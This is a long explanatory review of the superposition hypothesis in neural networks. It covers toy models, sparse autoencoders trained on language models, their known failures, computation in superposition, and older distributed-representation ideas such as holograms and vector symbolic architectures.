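With five features and two units, the network again keeps the two most important features at right angles if all five are always active. When Elhage and colleagues made the five equally important and active 5 percent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. To reduce the overlap of 0.31 between neighbors, the network lengthens its vectors and uses a negative bias. With a squared length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.2, for example, it outputs 1 for a feature at full strength and 0.17 instead of 0.31 for that feature's neighbors. But it outputs only 0.4 for a feature at half strength, and 0 for one below about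 0.17. If one of the five features becomes much rarer than the rest, the pentagon suddenly collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare one.

In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 units, arranging features in opposite pairs worked best over a wide range of sparsity, giving each feature half a dimension. Features also formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with two-thirds, three-quarters and two-fifths of a dimension per feature, respectively. The researchers suspect that these neat shapes are partly peculiar to their model.

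The hidden units of this network have no ReLU, so rotating all the feature directions together would not change the output, and it makes little sense to ask what a single unit represents. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to each hidden unit. When features were dense, each unit represented one feature. As features became sparser, polysemantic units appeared, sometimes alongside units that still represented only one feature. This links superposition to the polysemantic neurons it was meant to explain, at least in a small network.

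### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows *W*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to infer the feature directions from recorded activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used. For an activity vector *x*, the autoencoder first calculates the strength of each of its entries, and then adds up their directions:

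fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here *eᵢ* is the read-out vector of entry *i*, *dᵢ* is its direction, and *cᵢ* and *d₀* are biases. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

This quantity is close to Olshausen and Field's, but in their method each feature's strength in an image depends on the strengths of the others, whereas an autoencoder computes every strength in a single step. The single step makes the autoencoder fast enough for millions of entries, but limits it to features that can be detected with a weighted sum and a threshold.

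The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If an entry of length 1 should have a strength of 1, training favors the strength *f* that minimizes (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this by determining whether an entry is active separately from estimating its strength, or by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries.

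In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences and Arabic script. An early comparison, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found that learned directions were easier to explain than single neurons, random directions or the output of standard statistical methods. Chris Olah, one of the Anthropic researchers, said superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem", according to *What are polysemantic neurons*.

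The next year, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on activity from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model:

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Entries that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

An entry counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Raising or lowering an entry's activity changed the model's output in ways that fitted the entry's apparent meaning, so at least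 some of these directions affect what the model does.

Also in 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on activity from GPT-4. Shi and colleagues report that a change in training kept dead entries to 7 percent, compared with up to 90 percent in large dictionaries trained without the change.

### What the dictionaries get wrong

These numbers are not counts of the features in a model, because the researchers choose the dictionary size. Gemma Scope, which presents a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, warns that many of their entries probably overlap and that 30 million entries would not establish that there are 30 million features.

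Because the penalty favors merging features that occur together, it can also damage general features. If "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, the dictionary may learn one entry for the combination, and its "animal" entry then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Researchers call this absorption. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues reduced an absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 for features that record the first letter of a word. Their method requires small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on their own, so general entries must also cover cases that specific entries would otherwise cover for them. The method explained two percentage points less of the variance.

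Makelov and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries learned by autoencoders with one built from known properties. They used a task in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people a sentence refers to, because earlier research had established which properties the model tracks during this task. They calculated each property's direction by subtracting the overall average activity from the average activity when the property was present. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse than the dictionary of these directions on all three tests of whether the directions control the model's behavior. Autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences came close, though the researchers had also spent more effort on tuning them.

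Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists duplicate features, and features that change between training runs, among the known failures.

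### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with room to spare. A rotated local code is the simplest case, and sometimes the task itself requires mixing. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and approximate the two squares with ReLUs. A neuron that helps to calculate (*x* + *y*)² responds to both numbers, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who varies them separately. But there are only two features in a two-dimensional space, and no superposition.

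Random starting weights can also cause features to overlap. If each of 100 features settles in whichever of 1,000 neurons has the strongest initial weight for it, each pair of features has a one in 1,000 chance of landing in the same neuron. About five of the 4,950 pairs will therefore share a neuron, while roughly 900 neurons stay unused. Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that training can preserve such chance overlaps in simple networks that have at least as many neurons as features. Sparsity makes these overlaps harder to correct, because separating two features gains little if they are rarely active together.

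A third possibility is that the features are correlated. In the toy model, when two features always occurred together and the network had too few dimensions to represent them separately, it kept only their combination, (*a* + *b*)/√2. A neuron might respond to two things that seem unrelated to people but often occur together in the training data, for instance because of a camera artifact. This explanation is less convincing for the many language-model neurons whose meanings have no plausible connection.

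A feature may also span several dimensions rather than a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that altering activity within the plane of the circle changes the model's answers. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found that Llama 2-7b represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Moving the model's activity along this curve could influence which year it gave for a work.

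Curves are compatible with superposition, because the vector for a date can still be added to the vectors for other concepts. But they make it harder to count features. A dictionary might cover a curve with seven entries, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. If the curve occupies five dimensions, an observer would find seven overlapping features in a five-dimensional space, although all seven describe positions on a single scale.

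Even the observation that a neuron has several meanings needs careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the inputs that most strongly activated individual neurons in a language model, but found them about as often for random directions.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the old ones, which is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to compute absolute values. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, or 200 neurons for 100 features. Their network had only 40 neurons, but when the inputs were sparse, it learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features.

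In part of the solution, two inputs shared a neuron unequally. For example, one neuron might compute ReLU(2*a* − ½*b*) and send half its activity to the output for *a* and twice its activity to the output for *b*. If *b* is −1 and *a* is inactive, the neuron's activity is 0.5, so the output for *b* receives the correct value of 1 and the output for *a* receives only 0.25. If *a* is 1 and *b* is inactive, the output for *a* correctly receives 1, but the output for *b* receives 4. A second neuron therefore strongly inhibits the output for *b* whenever *a* is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

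Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived limits for a different task, in which each output should be on only if two particular inputs are both on. The number of on-off features that a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width *m*, provided that few are active at once. But a network of fixed depth and limited precision that must be adjustable to any list of input pairs can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* outputs, or roughly 100,000 for a width of 1,000, ignoring constants. A network built for one particular list may compute more outputs.

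Researchers have disputed whether training finds such solutions. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the others, which leaves an average squared error of 0.083 for an active input. Their network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with its 50 neurons.

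Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun's network first spread the inputs over 1,000 dimensions in random directions that were only nearly orthogonal, and a direct connection carried the resulting crosstalk to the output. This amounted to changing the task from ReLU(*x*) to

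ReLU(x) + Mx

where *M* mixes a little of the other inputs into each target. The network's advantage increased with the amount of mixing, up to a point, and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed it. A network that had learned with mixing fell back to the obvious strategy's error as soon as it trained without it.

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both of these studies, and Ferreira da Silva then found a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they removed the mixing and penalized the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Suppose an ignored input has an error of 1, while sharing neurons gives every input an error of 0.75. Ignoring half of the inputs and computing the rest perfectly gives an average penalty of 0.5 by either measure. Sharing gives 0.56 with squares but 0.32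 with fourth powers, so the change makes sharing the better option.

The trained network served all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto the neurons of another input that used the same number of neurons, the strongest output always switched to that of the second input. Ignoring half of the inputs would have given a loss about 28 times as high. The solution was imperfect because, to limit crosstalk, the network made its outputs smaller than they should have been. In this task, training found computation in superposition only when the loss penalized large errors heavily. With ordinary squared errors, the same network ignored half of the inputs.

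Kaarel Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear read-out tell, for any pair of its sparse inputs, whether both are on. Finding such a combination in a trained model therefore does not show that the model learned to compute it or that later layers depend on it.

### The evidence in language models

Overlap is unavoidable at the output of a language model. The smallest GPT-2 represents 50,257 tokens with vectors of 768 numbers, so the tokens' directions cannot all be orthogonal. Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this overlap helps explain why larger models predict text better. If the directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps average 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of the vectors, and in a toy model the loss falls at the same rate. In real models, they found that the part of the loss that depends on width falls as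 1/*m* to the power 0.91. Doubling the width would reduce that part to 53 percent of its original value, close to the predicted 50 percent. The match supports their explanation, but they did not measure the layers inside the models, and something else could produce a similar curve.

In the inner layers, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons that respond to a compound word and also to unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified the compound reliably, but the summed activations of three identified it almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they did not show that the layer had more features than neurons. They also found neurons that detected French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8 percent in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron that clearly detects a feature may have little effect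 on the model's predictions.

Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models should show less superposition, which could count against the hypothesis if it proved false. In these models, only some blocks of neurons run on each input, so extra neurons require less computation and there is less benefit to sharing them among concepts. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

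Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small networks whose features they chose, and have good indirect evidence for it in language models. Nobody has yet identified a language model's features well enough to count them and show that they outnumber a layer's dimensions. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks. But Shi and colleagues say that no study has measured how much of it comes from superposition and how much from the rival causes.

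## Which older ideas match the modern hypothesis

More than thirty years before the toy models of 2022, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the word "superposition" to define distributed representation. His definition covers most of the models from the hologram onward, so it is a useful starting point for comparing them with the modern hypothesis. However, it does not require features to outnumber dimensions, as the modern hypothesis does, and several of the older models do not meet that requirement.

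### Van Gelder's definition

In a doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder noted that researchers reported distributed representations in many places but described them very differently. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes van Gelder's 1991 survey of these descriptions. One common meaning was that a representation extends over many units, so that losing one unit does little harm. This is too broad, because a habit with a thousand cells of its own would qualify. Another was coarse coding, in which the broad ranges of several units overlap. But theories of reasoning that have nothing to do with neural networks use Venn diagrams, which also locate a thing by the overlap of broad regions.

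Van Gelder therefore proposed a stronger condition. Two contents are superposed if the same resources, whether units or weights, represent both. The dissertation describes this as "multiple contents represented over the same space". Van Gelder thought the condition excluded many kinds of representation but still covered the standard examples from "the brain, connectionism, psychology, or optics". The optical example is the hologram.

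One difficulty is that the degree of sharing depends on what one counts as a resource. A full Associative Net, for example, is heavily superposed if one counts its lines, since each belongs to dozens of patterns, but only lightly superposed if one counts its switches.

LibreTexts also objects that superposition does not separate neural networks from symbolic theories, since a semantic network can use one node for "has wings" in its descriptions of many birds. Not every trained network shares its units evenly. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, then removed the units one at a time. Removing units with more local roles caused more severe and specific deficits. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* holds that almost all representations have both local and distributed aspects, depending on which properties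 of the data one considers.

Van Gelder's later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, also concedes that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources "may be misguided", and that the essence of distribution might be some other property.

The main problem with matching the definition to the modern hypothesis is that it does not compare the number of concepts with the number of dimensions. It counts the concepts in a rotated local code as superposed because they share units, even though they do not outnumber the dimensions.

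The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Superpositional connectionism* that van Gelder's kind of superposition has more effect on what happens when a network learns something new than on what the network can do at one moment. The sudden forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found is one such effect, and it occurs whether or not the stored items outnumber the units.

### Thorpe's four codes

In 1989, the same year as van Gelder's dissertation, Simon Thorpe compared four ways to represent objects that each have one of four colors and one of four shapes. Three of them are the codes with sixteen, eight and four neurons from the introduction. The fourth, which Thorpe called semi-distributed, uses separate groups of neurons for color and shape, but the colors share neurons with each other, and so do the shapes. In Olah's description, for example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and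 E together represent square.

A code of this kind can work with six neurons. For example, green could activate neurons A and B, red A and C, blue B and C, and yellow all three, with D, E and F coding for shapes in the same way. A later unit can still detect red by computing A + C − B, which is 2 for red, 1 for yellow and 0 for green and blue. But if a red object and a green object appear together, they activate all three color neurons, just as yellow would.

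| Thorpe's name | Neurons | Active neurons per object | Can one weighted sum detect red? | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | Yes | No confusion |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | Yes | Unclear which color goes with which shape |
| Semi-distributed | 6 in this example | 4 to 6 | Yes | Two colors can look like a third |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4 | Usually not | Two objects can look like a third |

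In a 2023 note, Olah proposed that the codes combine two separate strategies, composition and superposition, rather than falling on a single scale from local to distributed, as their names suggest. The eight-neuron code uses composition, representing each object as a combination of a color and a shape. The four-neuron code uses superposition and has no feature for red.

The two strategies have different benefits. With composition, a network that has learned something about red circles and red squares can apply it to a red triangle, because all three activate the neuron for red. The four-neuron code does not allow this kind of generalization, but it represents four times as many objects as it has neurons. Olah points out that people often credit distributed representations with both benefits, although more of one tends to mean less of the other.

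The note also warns that detecting a property with a linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers train on a network's activity, does not prove that the network itself has a feature for that property. In the sixteen-neuron code, each neuron represents a particular combination of color and shape, but a probe can still detect red perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects.

### Do composition and superposition compete?

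Olah argues that the strategies compete because every combination of features a code must allow uses up a state that could have represented something else. A group of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states. If *n* features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own state, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one feature can be present at a time, the same neurons can represent about 2ᵐ features.

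The note gives only these extremes, but the cases between them can be worked out in the same way. If at most *k* features can be active together, the number of combinations is

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + …

with one term for each number of active features from zero to *k*. This total cannot exceed 2ᵐ. For 20 neurons, which have 1,048,576 states, the limits are:

| Features that can be active together | Largest possible number of features |
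|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,447 |
| 3 | 184 |
| 5 | 42 |
| 10 | 21 |
| Any number | 20 |

The argument therefore holds for on-off neurons, and the limit on the number of features falls sharply as more can be active at once. Allowing three active features instead of one reduces it from over a million to 184. If ten can be active together, sharing neurons gains at most one feature over a local code. Even these limits are generous, because they require only that each combination has its own state, not that a later layer can read it.

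The argument is less tight for neurons with graded activity, where the number of states depends on precision. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With *Z* = 10, the numbers *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.62 become 0.362. The first digit gives *x* rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining digits give *y* exactly. Both numbers can take any value at any time, so this method does not depend on sparsity. But it is very sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.05 in the packed number changes *y* by 0.5. Elhage and colleagues also doubt that networks use such methods widely, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before it could do much with them, and the abrupt steps are probably hard to learn. As long as noise limits how many states a network can distinguish, composition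 and superposition still compete for them.

How fast the number of features can grow depends on what one assumes about sparsity. If the number of active features stays fixed, compressed sensing allows the dictionary to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as Olah notes. The 2022 toy model instead gives each feature a fixed chance *p* of being active, so a larger dictionary also means more active features. For this case, Elhage and colleagues derive a limit that is only proportional to the number of dimensions *m*. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

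n = m / (p ln(1/p))

This comes to about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1 percent of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1 percent of the time.

### The models side by side

The table below shows how the main models do on the same tests. A unit is a neuron or its counterpart, such as a line in the Associative Net, a number in one of Plate's vectors or a spot on a holographic plate.

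| Model | Where sharing occurs | Can items outnumber units? | Is sparsity needed? | Read-out | Designed or learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologram | Storage medium, the counterpart of connections | Not without crosstalk | No, but reference beams must differ | Reference beam, no threshold | Designed; a fixed process records the scenes |
| Associative Net | Connections | Yes, about 7 pairs per line | Yes, few active lines per pattern | Sum and threshold | Patterns given; a fixed rule sets the switches |
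| Correlation matrix | Connections | Not without crosstalk | No, but keys must be nearly orthogonal | Weighted sum, no threshold | Patterns given; a fixed rule sets the weights |
| Coarse coding | Activity | Yes | Yes, few features present at once | Overlap of the active zones | Designed |
| Coarse-coded symbol memory | Activity | Yes, about 8 symbols per unit | Yes, few symbols present at once | Threshold on the symbol's own units | Designed |
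| Word-set units | Activity, and the connections to meanings | Yes in the calculation, not in the trained network | Yes, one word at a time and sparse meanings | All active units must agree | Designed in the calculation, learned in the simulation |
| Convolution memory | Activity | Yes for the vocabulary, no for the pairs in one trace | Yes, few pairs per trace | Unbinding, then the closest known vector | Designed, with random vectors |
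| Mixed selectivity | Activity | Not shown | No | Weighted sum and threshold | Observed in trained animals |
| Modern superposition | Activity | Yes, by definition | Yes, few features active at once | Weighted sum and ReLU, or a sparse decoder | Learned |

### The closest matches

Touretzky and Hinton's symbol memory resembles modern superposition most closely in how it behaves. It represents more symbols than it has units, can hold several at once and produces false ones when too many are active. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula for its capacity, which dates from 1988, can be rearranged to give the number of units *N* needed for *k* active symbols:

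N ≈ 2.7 × k × ln(α/P)

Here α is the number of possible symbols and *P* is the accepted chance of a ghost, or false symbol. Compressed sensing requires *m* = *C* × *k* × ln(*n*/*k*) measurements for *k* active features out of *n*. In both formulas, the required size is roughly proportional to the number of items active at once and grows only logarithmically with the number of possible items. The symbol memory is cruder because two symbols that share a unit activate it no more strongly than one does. Its designers also assigned units to symbols at random, whereas a neural network learns its directions during training.

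Plate's and Kanerva's vectors are the closest geometric match to the modern hypothesis. They belong to a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) describe "computing in superposition" as the distinguishing feature of these methods. The methods use a vocabulary of nearly orthogonal directions that can far outnumber the dimensions, and a vector holds only a few of them at a time. The clean-up memory removes crosstalk much as the ReLU does in the toy model, but it finds the best match among all known vectors, while a ReLU acts on each feature separately.

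The main difference is again where the directions come from. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) explains that these methods begin with random vectors and build new ones by explicit calculation. It calls this "fundamentally different" from how representations form in a network's layers during training. Random vectors are chosen the same way for every item, whereas a trained network can give an important feature its own dimension and put two rare features in opposite directions.

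The Associative Net is a close but more limited match. It too holds more patterns than it has lines, and needs sparsity and a threshold to tell them apart. But it recalls only one pattern at a time, and it requires each pattern to use only a few lines. Modern superposition instead requires that only a few features be active at once, though each feature can involve every neuron. In the three-color code, for example, red on its own changes the activity of the first unit, while green changes the activity of both.

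This difference is easy to miss because the formulas look alike. Tsodyks and Feigelman's limit for memories with sparse patterns is *N*/(2*f* ln(1/*f*)), where *f* is the fraction of units active in a pattern. Apart from the factor of 2, the toy model's limit has the same form, with *f* replaced by *p*, the chance that a feature is active. But Tsodyks and Feigelman's limit applies to memories stored in connections, and the toy model's applies to features represented in activity, so the similar formulas do not mean that the mechanisms are the same.

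Hinton and colleagues' calculation for word-set units comes close to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 result, but their trained network does not, because it had as many units as words. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network. Their toy model showed that training finds such a code by itself when sparsity makes it worthwhile.

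### The most misleading matches

The hologram is the most misleading match because both the idea and the word "superposition" seem to come from it. In physics, superposition means that waves add where they meet, or more generally that the sum of two solutions to a linear equation is also a solution. This does not imply more components than dimensions. For example, a sound recording of 1,000 samples is a sum of at most 1,000 regular waves, all at right angles to one another. A quantum bit can be in a superposition of two states in a two-dimensional space.

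Mixed selectivity is also a misleading match, because in the monkey recordings it added dimensions instead of reducing the number needed. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition would cause little interference in reaching for separate targets, because an arm can go to only one target at a time. Yet the motor cortex cells that Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded far outnumbered the coordinates of the movement, so a brain may not use superposition even when conditions favor it.

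Von der Malsburg's "superposition catastrophe" shares a word with the modern hypothesis but concerns the binding problem, which can arise even when all the features are orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues set this problem aside in a footnote and treat a red triangle next to a blue square as four features that occur together. Solving superposition in the modern sense would therefore not solve the binding problem.

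### What the modern researchers had read

The resemblances above could have arisen independently, so citations are better evidence of whether the modern researchers drew on the older models. The September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition* lists 57 works, including Donoho on compressed sensing, Olshausen and Field on sparse coding, Thorpe's four codes, Mikolov's work on word embeddings, and Ganguli and Sompolinsky's review of compressed sensing in the brain. It lists nothing by Gabor, Willshaw, Kohonen or Hopfield, nor the 1986 chapter on distributed representations.

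The researchers changed the ideas they did inherit. In compressed sensing, people choose the measurements, whereas the toy model learns its own directions and may ignore unimportant features. The researchers kept the mathematics of sparse coding but reversed the role of the neurons. Elhage and colleagues look for a sparse code hidden in the activity of neurons, whereas neuroscientists, they note, usually think of the neurons themselves as the sparse code for an input.

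Both citations and people connect research on word embeddings to the modern hypothesis. The first version of the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues did not cite Arora's work on words with several meanings or Goh's extension of it, but they added both to the later web version. Goh also co-wrote *Zoom In* and commented on the 2022 paper before publication, so the group could have learned of the idea from Goh directly.

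After readers pointed out the connection to vector symbolic architectures, Elhage and colleagues added it to the web version of their paper, but wrote that they did not understand this work deeply enough to review it in detail. Readers also told them about frames, a mathematical generalization of coordinate systems. One of these, the "Mercedes-Benz frame", consists of three directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement the toy model sometimes learns. In both cases, the group had arrived at similar ideas independently.

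One chain of citations leads back to the holographic models. The 2022 paper cites *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019), which describes how to store several complete networks in one set of weights. In the simplest version, each task has its own random list of signs, called its context. To store a network, one multiplies its weights by these signs and adds the result to the other networks' weights. To use it, one multiplies the input by the same signs.

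For example, suppose one unit has the weights (1, 2, 1, 2) for the first task and (2, 1, 3, 2) for the second. The contexts are (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), so the stored sum is

(1, −2, 1, −2) + (2, 1, −3, −2) = (3, −1, −2, −4)

For an input of (1, 1, 1, 1), the first context gives 3 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 6 and the second gives 3 − 1 + 2 + 4 = 8, exactly the outputs of the two separate units. Random contexts usually produce some crosstalk, but its typical size relative to the signal shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

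Cheung and colleagues tested the method on 50 tasks in turn. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a new way. After training, a standard network averaged 61.8 percent accuracy on the last ten tasks, compared with 97.6 percent for the network with random signs. Choosing the context requires knowing which task is being performed.

Another version replaces the signs with complex numbers of amplitude 1 and random phase. Multiplying by the conjugate cancels the phase of the wanted network and leaves the others scrambled, just as an evenly bright reference beam does in a hologram. The resemblance has a historical source. Cheung and colleagues say that Kanerva's work inspired their view of the weights as a memory. Kanerva's vectors are closely related to Plate's, and Plate counted the Edinburgh group's Correlograph among the forerunners of convolution memory.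 *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) still cites Gabor's 1968 note and Willshaw alongside Plate and Kanerva.

The chain passes on the idea of superposed storage, but not the idea that features outnumber dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe the work of Cheung's group as related to, but separate from, the research that led to their hypothesis. They suggest that one could view a stored network as a large set of features that always occur together. Shi and colleagues leave such methods out of their survey because these methods combine whole models in one set of weights instead of features within one network. The 2022 paper also cites Plate's encyclopedia article *Distributed representations* directly, but only in its footnote on the binding problem.

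Some researchers have worked in both traditions. Olshausen helped develop sparse coding, co-wrote the 2019 paper on storing several models, and co-wrote the 2021 review of vector symbolic architectures with Kleyko, Kanerva and others. Bricken, whose thesis connects Kanerva's memory with attention, was among the readers who told the Anthropic group about earlier work it had missed. He later helped Templeton and colleagues train autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. More recent papers also cite both traditions together. Liu and colleagues, for example, list Smolensky's tensor products alongside compressed sensing, mixed selectivity and the toy models.
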